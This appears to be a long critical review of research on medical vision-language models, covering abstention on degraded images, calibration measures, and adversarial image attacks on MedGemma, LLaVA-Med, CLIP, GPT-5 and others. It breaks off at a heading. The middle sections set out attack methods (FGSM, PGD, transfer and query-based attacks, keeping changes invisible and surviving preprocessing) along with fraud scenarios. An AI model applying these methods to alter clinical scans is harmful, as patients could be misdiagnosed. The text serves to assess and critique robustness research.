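Hao and Floresca tested three models on retinal photographs, skin images and yes-or-no radiology questions, and told them to choose "I don't know" if they could not answer with confidence. Two of the models were of little use for this test. LLaVA-Med never abstained on clean images. Ovis abstained on all 2,930 clean retinal photographs, so it would have scored perfectly on a benchmark that contained only unreadable images.

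The researchers tested the remaining model, MedGemma, on cases it had answered correctly and confidently with clean images. They added noise or blur in steps until the picture was completely black. The breaking point for each set of images was the first step at which the share of confident correct answers was no higher than always giving the same answer would score. The table shows how MedGemma responded at that step.

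| Images | Degradation | Still answered | Answered wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retinal photographs | blur | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Retinal photographs | noise | 64.8% | 37.9% |
| Radiology questions | noise | 84.4% | 17.2% |
| Radiology questions | blur | 86.7% | 19.5% |
| Skin images | noise | 100% | 63.6% |
| Skin images | blur | 100% | 65.0% |

Both columns are shares of all the selected cases. Hao and Floresca call any answer at the breaking point a "mirage", whether or not it is correct. That seems too harsh for the radiology questions, where 67.2% of the cases still got a correct answer under either kind of degradation. The failure is clear on the skin images, where MedGemma was wrong on almost two-thirds of the cases and never abstained. When the images were entirely black, it diagnosed actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch of skin) in all 346 cases.

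On black retinal images, by contrast, MedGemma abstained every time when "I don't know" was the last option. When the researchers moved that option to the beginning or middle of the list, abstention fell from 100% to zero. The model's apparent caution depended on the option's position, so a researcher testing a single order could have concluded either that it always abstains on black images or that it never does.

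In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) gave an unnamed frontier model 60 questions from an Italian medical exam, each with its image replaced by a white rectangle, and explicitly allowed it to abstain. The model pointed out the problem on 35 questions but still gave a confident answer to 29 of those.

Answering without the image was sometimes reasonable. Earlier tests had shown that the model could answer 38 of the 60 questions correctly from the text alone. A response such as "The image is missing, but the history suggests C" may be more useful than an abstention, provided that the user notices the warning. The model's abstentions were also fragile. When the researchers claimed that three specialists had agreed on a particular answer, the model answered all six questions on which it had abstained in that test.

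### Confidence as agreement among repeated answers

A model could also respond to a poor image by becoming less confident, without saying so. Liu and colleagues measured this by asking each question ten times, with a setting that makes the replies partly random, and checking how often the answers agreed. If p_i is the share of the ten answers that chose option i, and K is the number of options, then:

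H = −Σ p_i log p_i

confidence = 1 − H / log K

H is the entropy of the answers, which is zero if they all agree and has a maximum of log K if they split evenly among the K options. The calibration shift is average confidence minus accuracy, so a positive value means overconfidence.

Suppose a question has four options and a model answers A seven times, B twice and C once. With natural logarithms, H = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.802. Dividing by log 4, which is 1.386, gives 0.58, so the confidence is 0.42. Other splits give these values:

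| Ten answers | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10 the same | 1.00 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.77 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.42 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 |
| 3, 3, 2 and 2 | 0.01 |

On this scale, a model that splits its answers evenly between two options counts as more confident than one that splits them 7-2-1. If a model split its answers 7-2-1 on many questions and its most common answer was right 70% of the time, most people would call it well calibrated, but its shift would be 0.42 − 0.70 = −0.28, which counts as underconfidence. With four options, the confidence score can never exceed the share of the most common answer, so a positive shift, if anything, understates overconfidence.

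Liu and colleagues report a positive shift for all 40 models at every severity level, including on clean images. The shift grew from L0 (clean) to L2 (the more severe of the radiologists' two levels) in commercial, open general-purpose and medical models. At the severe level, less accurate models generally had larger shifts. The researchers plot the values but don't list them in a table, and in the text they compare strong models with weak ones but don't give separate numbers for the three groups.

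### The "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect"

Liu and colleagues name this pattern after the Dunning-Kruger effect in psychology, in which people with limited ability overestimate their competence. They define two forms of it, one within a model and one between models, and both definitions have problems.

A model shows the effect if its accuracy falls from L0 to L2 while its calibration shift stays the same or grows. But if the shift stays the same, confidence fell exactly as much as accuracy did. Suppose a model had the 40 models' average accuracies, 61.5% on clean images and 55.7% at L2, and its confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.742. Its shift would be 0.185 both times. The model would be overconfident at both levels, but its confidence would have dropped by the same 5.8 points as its accuracy, and the definition would still count it as "unaware" of its decline.

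The reported results are stronger than that, because the shift grew in every model, which means that confidence fell by less than accuracy or didn't fall at all. The growth may still be small. If average confidence stayed constant, the average shift would grow by 5.8 points, as much as accuracy fell.

The comparison between models is weaker evidence, because the shift is confidence minus accuracy. Two models with an identical confidence of 0.85 and accuracies of 70% and 45% have shifts of 0.15 and 0.40, so the less accurate model appears more overconfident. At L2, the commercial models averaged 60.2% accuracy, the medical ones 57.9% and the open general-purpose ones 52.8%. If all three groups had equal confidence, the open models' shift would still be about 7 points larger than the commercial models'. Showing that weaker models are really more confident than they should be would require comparing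 the confidence scores themselves.

Agreement may not measure confidence in the image at all. A model that always picked option A would have a confidence of 1. In earlier tests by Felizzi's team, the model answered 38 of the 60 exam questions correctly ten times out of ten, both with the image and without it. Those tests used the least random setting, so high agreement was likely anyway, but they show that answers can be perfectly consistent without depending on the image.

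The single-letter format also meant that models could express doubt only by varying their answers. Abstaining would usually have been wrong anyway, since the radiologists had kept only images that could still be read. The results therefore support the claim that models are overconfident on clean images and somewhat more so on degraded ones, which is narrower than the name suggests. They do not show whether the models could recognise an unreadable image.

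For a hospital, the average gap may matter less than whether confidence is lower on the wrong answers. Suppose two models are both 60% accurate with an average confidence of 0.80. The first has a confidence of 1.0 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, while the second always has 0.8. Their calibration shifts are identical, but only the first model's confidence could help a doctor decide which answers to check.

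Hao and Floresca tested this for MedGemma, using the entropy of its output probabilities instead of repeated answers. At the breaking point, wrong answers usually had higher entropy than correct ones, with medians of 0.72 and 0.39 on noisy skin images. On noisy retinal photographs, wrong answers had the lower median, 0.44 compared with 0.50. Entropy also became a weaker sign of error as the images got worse. Past the breaking point for blurred skin images, 78.5% of wrong answers had entropy low enough to count as confident, so a hospital that sent only uncertain answers to a doctor would have missed most of the errors.

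## How is an adversarial image made, and what must the attacker know?

An attacker who wants to cause a wrong diagnosis can work out which small pixel changes would mislead a particular model. These changes can do more harm, with less visible damage to the image, than the noise and blur in the earlier tests, which did not depend on the model.

### The gradient and the one-step attack

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. A common choice is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. When p falls from 0.88 to 0.13, the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.04. For a generative model, the loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the correct answer.

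During training, software calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each of the model's weights changes, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates the gradient for the pixels instead. This gives one number per pixel, which is positive if brightening the pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would.

The attacker also sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel may change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the whole budget in a single step:

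x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is the correct answer and θ is the model's weights. The sign function reduces each value in the gradient to its sign, +1 or −1. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "no pneumonia", replaces y with that answer and subtracts the change instead of adding it.

### A linear example

The toy model described earlier shows what FGSM does. Suppose it processes a greyscale scan of 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 values on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score z is a weighted sum of these values plus a constant, where each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The model's probability of disease is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). One diseased scan has a score of 2, which gives a probability of 88%.

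With a budget of 2/255, or about 0.0078, FGSM darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.000078, but all 50,176 together lower it by 3.9. The score falls to −1.9, and the probability of disease falls to 13%.

If each pixel is instead brightened or darkened at random, with equal probability, the score typically shifts by only 0.000078 × √50,176, or about 0.018. The probability of disease stays at about 88%.

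Even random changes of 10% of the intensity range, which would make the scan visibly grainy, would typically move this score by only 0.22. Tests with random noise therefore provide no evidence about the worst case.

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, found the same contrast in a version of LLaVA-Med. A calculated change to an image of a healthy retina made the model report advanced diabetic eye disease, while random changes of the same size were harmless. The paper suggests that ordinary noise from scanners, compression and transmission could cause the same failures without an attacker. The result with random changes is evidence against this, but it doesn't rule it out because real artefacts are not purely random.

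Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts part of that account with measurements showing that the tested networks were less linear in the direction of an FGSM change than in a random direction.

### Repeating the step

Because a real network is not linear, the gradient at the original image is a reliable guide only for very small changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, lightly adapted, each step is:

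x^(t+1) = Π[x^t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x^t, y))]

The step size is α, and x^t is the image after t steps. The projection, Π, returns any pixel that exceeds the budget to the nearest permitted value. For example, with a budget of 4 grey levels and a step size of 2, a pixel that starts at 120 might move to 122 and then 124. A third step in the same direction would take it to 126, so the projection returns it to 124. If the gradient changes sign before the third step, the pixel moves down to 122 instead.

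*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that altered pixels must also stay within the valid range, which is 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image. The black background of an X-ray can therefore only get brighter.

PGD could get stuck on a fairly harmless change when a much more harmful one exists nearby. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were all similar. They conjecture that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. Their images were handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the conjecture may not hold for a large medical model. Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might find harmful changes that this one missed.

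### White-box, transfer and query-based attacks

FGSM and PGD need the gradient, which is calculated using the model's weights. An attack that uses the weights is called a white-box attack. Anyone can download MedGemma, so anyone with suitable hardware can attack the published version this way. If a hospital trains its own private version, attackers won't have its exact weights, but the public model is probably still a good substitute for calculating the gradient.

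In a transfer attack, the attacker calculates the change on a substitute model and hopes that the target makes the same mistake. How well this works depends partly on how similar the two models are. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) tested image-only classifiers for eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. White-box PGD reduced all three to 0% accuracy. Transfer attacks calculated on a second model with the same architecture reduced accuracy to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%, respectively.

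Few attackers would have such a close copy of their target. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, using four public versions of CLIP to make images meant to mislead other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker can send the target few or no queries, but knows how software usually resizes images and adjusts their contrast. The attacker may also alter the prompt, which makes the threat model less useful for judging image attacks alone, since someone who controls the prompt may not need to alter the scan.

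A white-box attack can also work with access to only part of a model. Loughzali and colleagues used the weights of MedITok, the image encoder in their version of LLaVA-Med, but not the language model, the question or the correct answer. They changed the pixels to push the encoder's internal representation of the image far from the original, and the language model then produced wrong answers. The test used only 20 images from each of three datasets, but it is direct evidence that a weakness in a shared encoder can carry over to a generative model.

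Finally, a query-based attacker has no weights and learns only from the target's responses. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate a slope by adding a small pattern u to the image, subtracting the same pattern, and comparing the losses:

slope along u ≈ [L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)] / 2h

The number h sets the size of the trial change. Testing every pixel of a 224 × 224 image separately would take 100,352 queries per gradient estimate. If the attacker considers only smooth patterns defined by a 16 × 16 grid, 512 queries are enough.

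*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* reports attacks that favour smooth patterns in this way. They changed many correct answers from MedGemma and a small Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, so keeping a model's weights secret is not enough to protect it. However, the attacker needs the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. Returning only the chosen answer would make the attack harder, and limiting or logging queries would make it slower and riskier for the attacker.

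### How visible the changes are

A budget of 16/255 allows each pixel to change by up to about 6% of the intensity range. The corresponding change in density on a CT scan depends on the preprocessing. The last two columns below use the density ranges, in Hounsfield units, of MedGemma 1.5's red and blue channels.

| Budget | Grey levels | Share of range | Wide CT range (−1024 to 1024) | Brain CT range (0 to 80) |
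| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 2 | 0.8% | 16 units | 0.6 units |
| 4/255 | 4 | 1.6% | 32 units | 1.3 units |
| 8/255 | 8 | 3.1% | 64 units | 2.5 units |
| 16/255 | 16 | 6.3% | 129 units | 5.0 units |

The table assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Loughzali and colleagues used a scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide, so their budget of 8/255 for LLaVA-Med allows a change of 4 grey levels rather than 8. Finlayson and colleagues give their budget as 0.02, which is about 5 grey levels on the first scale or 2.5 on the second. Ignoring the scale can make a comparison of two budgets wrong by a factor of two.

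Small changes can also become more visible when a radiologist increases the contrast. Stretching a quarter of the intensity range across the whole display turns a change of about 6% of the original range into about 25% of the displayed range.

Changes to greyscale images are harder to hide. Most vision-language models expect three colour channels, and an attack that changes each one separately leaves coloured specks on a grey X-ray. An attacker can avoid this by changing all three channels equally, but then their effects on the model's score may partly cancel. If a pixel's red, green and blue weights are 0.01, 0.01 and −0.01, separate changes of up to ε per channel can move the score by 0.03ε, while equal changes can move it by only 0.01ε. This fits the query-based study, where attacks that could change only brightness were less effective than those that could also change colour.

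Ghosh and colleagues tried to hide their changes by keeping them out of the diagnostically important region. Their human ratings don't support their description of the results as imperceptible. Three medical interns rated the images' quality at 3.5 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant noticeable changes in an image that was still interpretable and 5 meant no visible difference from the original. The main tests used a perturbation budget of 16/255.

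Some attacks limit the area of the change instead of its strength. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* describes attacks that alter a single pixel by any amount. Finlayson and colleagues also made adversarial patches, which are patterns that work when added to almost any image. A person would easily notice a patch, so patches are mainly a threat where no one views the images.

### What happens on the way to the model

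An attacker usually calculates changes in fractions of a grey level, but an 8-bit file stores only whole levels. The smallest budget that Loughzali and colleagues tested was 0.5/255 on their wider scale, or a quarter of a grey level, which would be rounded away when the image was saved in 8 bits. Many scanners store 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 levels, so a change of 2/255 covers about 32 of them. But converting the image to 256 levels before it reaches the model can still remove the finest changes.

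Shrinking a scan by averaging blocks of pixels weakens random noise, but an attacker who knows how the scan is resized can shift every pixel in a block by the same amount, which averaging preserves. An attacker who gets the resizing or cropping wrong may lose much of the effect, because the pattern no longer lines up with the pixels the model receives.

JPEG compression tends to weaken a finely speckled change more than a smooth one. Attackers can allow for this too by including the compression in their calculations. These steps mainly hinder attackers who don't know how the hospital or service prepares its images.

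### Who would alter a scan

Finlayson and colleagues offered their 2018 paper as the first thorough discussion of such attacks on medical systems. They argued that medicine is an attractive target because a diagnosis often determines who gets paid, and cited an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. They imagined a future in which insurers and regulators rely on diagnostic models, and described several people who might gain from misleading them:

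| Attacker | What they would alter | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dermatologist | photographs of borderline skin lesions sent to an insurer | payment for unnecessary surgery |
| Company running a drug trial | chest scans that measure tumours | a better trial result |
| Insurer | retinal photographs showing mild disease | fewer operations to pay for |
| Ophthalmologist | the camera, by sticking a patch on its lens | more positive diagnoses |

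All four examples are hypothetical. The dermatology example draws on a real fraud, in which a Florida dermatologist performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, but he did not need to fool an AI system.

The argument reached a wider audience the next year, when Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) published *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* in *Science*. The article paid much less attention to images than the 2018 paper. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson says this was intentional and that the 2018 paper focused on images because most prominent research on attacks and on medical AI did too. Billing codes may be an easier target. The 2018 paper notes that some providers already raise their payments, without using gradients, by choosing certain combinations of codes.

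### Why such attacks may be unlikely

One objection is that anyone who can alter a scan has easier ways to cheat. A dishonest doctor could submit another patient's scan, and an intruder in a hospital's computer system could edit the report or delete the file.

Finlayson and colleagues reply that medical images can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could compare a new scan with the patient's earlier ones, or search for the same anatomy under another patient's name. Either check could expose a swapped image, but an adversarial change leaves the anatomy intact. The fraud would be especially hard to prove in borderline cases, where specialists often disagree about the diagnosis.

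This reply is convincing for fraud by insiders, provided that the insurer makes such checks and lets a model decide, but less so for an outsider who wants to harm a patient. A radiologist who reads the altered scan would still see the tumour, so the attack works only if nobody reads the scan or the reader defers to the model. Forging a visible tumour might be more effective, since it could also fool people. *Jekyll* (2021) explores the use of generative models for this kind of medical fraud.

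An attacker also needs both access to the image and knowledge of the model. The dermatologist controls the photographs but probably has no access to the insurer's weights, and so would have to rely on transfer attacks or slow experiments with real claims. Transfer is more plausible now that models share public encoders than it would be against a secret, purpose-built model. A patch on the lens does not require breaking into a computer, and a digital fingerprint taken when the camera saves the image would not reveal it.

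Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whose members helped write the *Science* article, acknowledged in 2019 that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research. None of the medical studies discussed here documents a real attack on a clinical system. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, though a successful attack on a borderline scan would look like an ordinary disagreement about the diagnosis.

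## How often do adversarial images change the diagnosis?

If an attacker has the model's weights, changing each pixel by a single grey level can make almost every answer wrong. Attackers without the weights succeed less often, but in published tests they still changed many answers from models such as MedGemma and GPT-5. The studies define success differently, so their results can't be combined into a single rate.

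### Attacks that use the weights

The largest relative drop comes from the original CLIP, a contrastive model. In *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) attacked it with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 1/255. Its average accuracy over 16 datasets, mostly of everyday photographs, fell from 61.5% to 2.7%. One of the datasets, PCAM, contains small microscope images of tissue with or without a tumour, and accuracy there fell from 52.0% to 0.08%.

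Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so CLIP did no better than chance on these tissue images even before the attack. The result still shows that an attacker who knows the correct label can make the model mislabel nearly every image, whereas noise tends to push it towards guessing. CLIP is not a medical model, but BiomedCLIP has the same basic design and is probably vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

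Generative models lost less accuracy in the one study that compares several of them. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) mainly proposes a defence, but it also tests undefended models against PGD attacks, using questions from OmniMedVQA, a multiple-choice dataset covering eight types of medical image.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
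| MedGemma 4B | 68.8% | 54.4% | 14.4 | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 61.5% | 52.6% | 8.9 | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 78.0% | 59.5% | 18.5 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, fine-tuned on OmniMedVQA | 95.4% | 26.1% | 69.4 | 72.7% |

The first three models' scores for each type of image are whole percentages, which suggests that the researchers used only 100 questions per type, or 800 in all. That gives each overall score a margin of error of about 3 points either way, which is too small to explain the drops. But with only 100 questions per type, chance could explain the differences between image types, such as MedGemma's loss of 10 points on fundus photographs and 20 on ultrasound.

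Surprisingly, fine-tuning made Qwen3-VL much more accurate on clean images but much less accurate under attack (last row). Perhaps the extra training taught the model to rely on fine details that an attacker can easily change. The attack on the off-the-shelf models may also have been weak. CLIP lost nearly all its accuracy to a change of one grey level, so it would be odd if MedGemma kept four-fifths of its accuracy under a well-run white-box attack. The researchers' formulas calculate the gradient on the model under attack, but if they actually reused images made for the fine-tuned model, the other models faced only a transfer attack. The researchers don't state the perturbation budget in their experimental setup, which makes the strength of the attack harder to judge.

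So MedGemma's worst-case accuracy is at most 54.4%, and probably well below that. For LLaVA-Med, the most direct evidence is still the attack on its image encoder by Loughzali and colleagues, who used 60 images.

White-box access doesn't guarantee a large effect. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) covers FGSM and PGD attacks on CLIPSeg, a model that outlines whatever structure the user names. The paper describes the attacks as successful but the decrease in Dice score as "marginal". The Dice score is twice the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. This result comes from only one model. One possible reason for the small effect is that an outline depends on thousands of separate pixel decisions, and the attacker has to change many of them.

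#### When the attacker doesn't know the question

An attacker who alters a scan may not know what a doctor will ask about it. In *SPARTA*, Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) looked for image changes that work with many prompts. They optimized the image change to increase the harm while adjusting a piece of text to reduce it, so the final change should depend less on any particular wording. Across three medical models and four VQA datasets, the attack's average success rate was 67%, compared with 62% for an existing method.

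The 62% success rate may be the more important number, since it suggests that attacks carry over between prompts fairly well even without the new technique. An attacker's ignorance of the question is therefore probably weak protection. But a success rate like this is hard to interpret unless it excludes questions the models got wrong anyway.

### Attacks calculated on other models

The broadest transfer test is by Ghosh and colleagues, who used six target models and 1,000 images of six types (X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound, mammography and skin). For each image, GPT-4 wrote a false version of the findings by changing a few words, such as "left" to "right". The attack, MedFocusLeak, then altered patches of the image's background until their features in four versions of CLIP resembled those of a picture containing the false text. It could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a 0–255 scale.

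The table gives the attack's score on each target, from 0 to 1. A language model produced the scores by comparing each target's reports on the clean and altered images. The last two columns give the highest and lowest scores among five earlier attacks, which the researchers also ran.

| Target model | MedFocusLeak | Best earlier attack | Worst earlier attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL 8B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
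| QwenVL 7B | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision (medical) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| MedVLM-R1 (medical) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

MedFocusLeak scored highest on every model, but only by 0.05 to 0.10. Scores varied more between target models than between attacks. The two commercial models resisted better than three of the four open ones. The two medical models had very different scores, so medical training doesn't explain the differences between models.

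The threat model allows the attacker to alter the prompt, but the researchers used the same prompt for the clean and altered images, so these scores should reflect the image alone. Even the "text only" version of the attack, which scored 0.62 on QwenVL compared with 0.47 for the "image only" version, altered the images. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.81, and unaltered images would score 1. "Text only" presumably refers to the picture that the attack imitated, not to an attack on the prompt.

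#### The effect of the budget

Ghosh and colleagues also tried smaller changes on three of the models:

| Budget | QwenVL 7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 | Image similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 8/255 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 16/255 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.85–0.87 |

Two scores in the last row differ by 0.01 from the main results. With a quarter of the budget, the attack kept 58% of its score on QwenVL and 69% on Gemini. To stay hidden, an attacker could therefore use much fainter changes and still have some success. The researchers write that their attack gains more from a larger budget than two earlier attacks do, but the table only has results for theirs.

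Knowing the model's weights seems to matter more than having a large budget. The white-box attack on CLIP left almost no correct answers with a sixteenth of the budget used in the main transfer test.

#### Differences between image types

BioMedLlama-Vision had the most uneven results. MedFocusLeak scored 0.93 on the model's MRI reports and 0.29 on its mammography reports. The earlier attacks scored 0.81 to 0.87 on MRI and 0.03 to 0.22 on mammography. Since all six attacks scored much higher on MRI, the scores may depend more on how this model writes about each image type than on how good the attacks are. If its MRI reports vary a lot anyway, for instance, almost any change to the image could produce a high score.

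The paper labels the ultrasound results for BioMedLlama-Vision and GPT-5 "predicted" without explaining the term, so they may not be measurements. The researchers expect their attack to be weaker on pathology slides, which have little background to alter, but they didn't test any.

### Attacks that only query the model

*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* tested MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and Qwen3-VL 4B with attacks that rely on the target model's next-token scores. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MedXpertQA, a difficult medical exam benchmark, about images that included X-rays and other scans, pathology slides and heart traces. The attacks changed more than 40% of the answers that the models had got right on the clean images.

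The percentage of answers changed by an attack refers only to answers that were originally correct. If a model answers 30% of the questions correctly and the attack changes 40% of those answers, accuracy falls by 12 points, from 30% to 18%. Some correct answers to hard questions are lucky guesses. If the model scores the right option only slightly above the others, a tiny change to the image can make it choose a different one. A useful control would be to apply random changes of the same size and count how many correct answers they overturn.

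The attack's practicality depends on the number of queries and the size of the budget, but the abstract gives neither. An attacker could easily hide 100 queries per image in normal use, but not 100,000.

The result also adds to the doubts about the white-box test of MedGemma, in which PGD overturned about 21% of the 4-billion-parameter model's correct answers, assuming that no wrong answer became right. An attacker with the weights can do everything a query-based attacker can, so a strong white-box attack on the same questions should succeed at least as often. The harder questions in the query-based test may explain part of the gap.

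### What the judge's score measures

MedFocusLeak's score of 0.79 on InternVL comes from GPT-4, which compared the model's report on the clean image with its report on the altered one. The score does not mean that 79% of the diagnoses changed. GPT-4's instructions were to give 0.9 or more if a critical detail had changed, 0.4 to 0.6 if the change was ambiguous or very minor, and close to 0 if the new report described a different kind of scan.

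Ghosh and colleagues call the result a score in some places and a success rate in others, and give no threshold above which an attack counts as successful. If the figure is an average, a result of 0.5 could mean that half the reports changed completely and the rest not at all, or that every report changed slightly.

Even a high rating doesn't require a different diagnosis. For example, the instructions count a change from "mild stenosis" (a slight narrowing) to "severe stenosis" as successful. That error could lead to an unnecessary operation, but the condition named would still be correct.

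The comparison also doesn't check either report against the correct findings. If a model missed a tumour on the clean scan but reported it on the altered one, the judge would count this as a successful attack, although the patient would be better off. Ghosh and colleagues had the correct findings for all their images, so they could have asked GPT-4 to compare both reports with those findings.

#### Changes that the attack did not cause

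The wording of a model's report might change for reasons that have little to do with the attack. The researchers reduced this variation by fixing the random seed and the other settings, but even a harmless change to an image can alter the text. They didn't use the judge to rate reports on images with random changes of the same size, which would have shown how high the score can get without an attack.

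Another test gives a rough limit on how much harmless variation adds to the scores. Removing the largest of the four CLIP models from the calculation lowered the score to 0.04 on Gemini and 0.03 on MedVLM-R1. Harmless variation should have affected those reports too, so it probably adds very little to these two models' scores. On QwenVL, the score fell only to 0.32, so up to 0.32 of its original 0.75 could be unrelated to successful attacks. The test didn't include InternVL, which had the highest score.

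#### Errors the model would have made anyway

Ghosh and colleagues also ran a classification test on 100 chest X-rays, in which an attack succeeded if it led to a wrong label, a seemingly more concrete criterion than a judge's rating. The success rate on BioMedLlama-Vision was above 90%, but it is unclear whether they excluded X-rays that the model had already mislabelled. If they didn't, even a useless attack would have a 70% success rate against a model with a clean accuracy of 30%. They don't report the clean accuracy in their account of the test.

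The results for MedGemma from Pramana and colleagues show how much the definition matters. Accuracy fell from 68.75% to 54.38%, and a researcher could summarise this in three ways:

- The attack lowered accuracy by 14 points.
- It overturned 21% of the correct answers, if no wrong answer became right.
- It had a success rate of 46%, counting every wrong answer on an attacked image.

The second figure best measures how often an attack changes a correct diagnosis, and the query-based study reports the same kind of figure. The third figure mixes the attack's effect with the model's ordinary mistakes.

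Some studies measure robustness without counting answers. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) uses AUC to measure how a medical version of CLIP performs under a 20-step PGD attack. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Because AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off between "diseased" and "healthy", it doesn't show how many patients would get a different diagnosis.

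*VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) uses two language models as independent judges to rate each attack on eight criteria. Two judges are better than one because disagreement between them would reveal unreliable ratings, but if they share a bias, they will agree and still be wrong. The paper then converts the ratings to z-scores, which measure how far a result lies from the average of its group. Z-scores are useful for ranking, but they don't show the absolute level of harm, since they would stay the same if every model became twice as easy to mislead.

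### Whether people can see the changes

Ghosh and colleagues used two methods to check how visible their changes were. In the automatic check, they embedded the clean and altered images with a medical version of CLIP and computed the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which averaged 0.85 for MedFocusLeak.

Embedding similarity is a questionable measure of what people notice. An adversarial change moves an image's embedding far while barely altering its appearance. A low similarity could therefore mean that the attack is strong rather than visible, and a visible mark that the encoder ignores would leave the similarity high. The score is also hard to interpret without a reference point. If X-rays of two different patients' chests had a similarity of 0.9, a score of 0.85 for two versions of the same X-ray would not be reassuring.

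The human check is better evidence. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated 30 cases for each type of image on scales from 1 to 5. They rated image quality, where 3 means noticeable changes, and how misleading the new report was, where 3 means mildly misleading and 5 means likely to cause a serious diagnostic error.

| Attack | Similarity | Image quality | Misleading text | Overall success |
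| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedFocusLeak | 0.85 | 3.5 | 3.94 | 3.75 |
| M-Attack | 0.75 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| FOA-Attack | 0.59 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

The interns ranked the three attacks by image quality in the same order as the medical CLIP did, so the automatic measure has some value. Three attacks are too few to show that the measure would also rank subtler differences correctly.

The interns' ratings don't test whether the attack is stealthy enough to deceive human experts, although Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it is. The interns judged image quality relative to the original, which a radiologist reading an altered scan would not have, so changes may be harder to notice in practice than the ratings suggest. But an experienced radiologist might notice changes that an intern would miss. A more direct test would ask radiologists to pick out the altered scans from a set with equal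 numbers of altered and untouched ones. If they were right about half the time, the changes would be invisible for practical purposes.

Ratings at several budgets would also help. The researchers report none for the 4/255 images, which are presumably the hardest to notice and still kept more than half of the attack's score.

### A combined score with two formulas

Ghosh and colleagues combine the judge's score with the image similarity to reward attacks that are both effective and hard to see. Their formula is a geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers' product. For InternVL, this gives √(0.79 × 0.85), or 0.82, but the main table lists 0.67, which is the product without the square root.

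Another table, for versions of the attack that each omit one CLIP model, mostly uses the square root of the product as the combined score. This makes some weakened versions look better than the full attack. Removing one model lowers the judge's score on QwenVL from 0.75 to 0.52, yet the reported combined score rises from 0.63 to 0.66. If both combined scores are calculated as products, the score falls from about 0.64 to 0.43.

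The text and the tables are also inconsistent about GPT-5. In the text, MedFocusLeak's combined score is 0.408, nearly double the 0.225 of the strongest earlier attack. In the main table, the strongest earlier attack is AttackVLM, with 0.33, so the improvement is only about a fifth. The 0.225 seems to belong to M-Attack, which the table lists at 0.22. That number is doubtful too, because M-Attack's combined scores on GPT-5 for the six types of image range from 0.26 to 0.29, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts.

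The combined score is not very useful for comparing models. The similarity depends only on the images, so it multiplies every model's score by the same 0.85. The judge's scores are more informative, but errors like these are a reason not to rely on differences of a few hundredths.

### Whether reasoning models resist better

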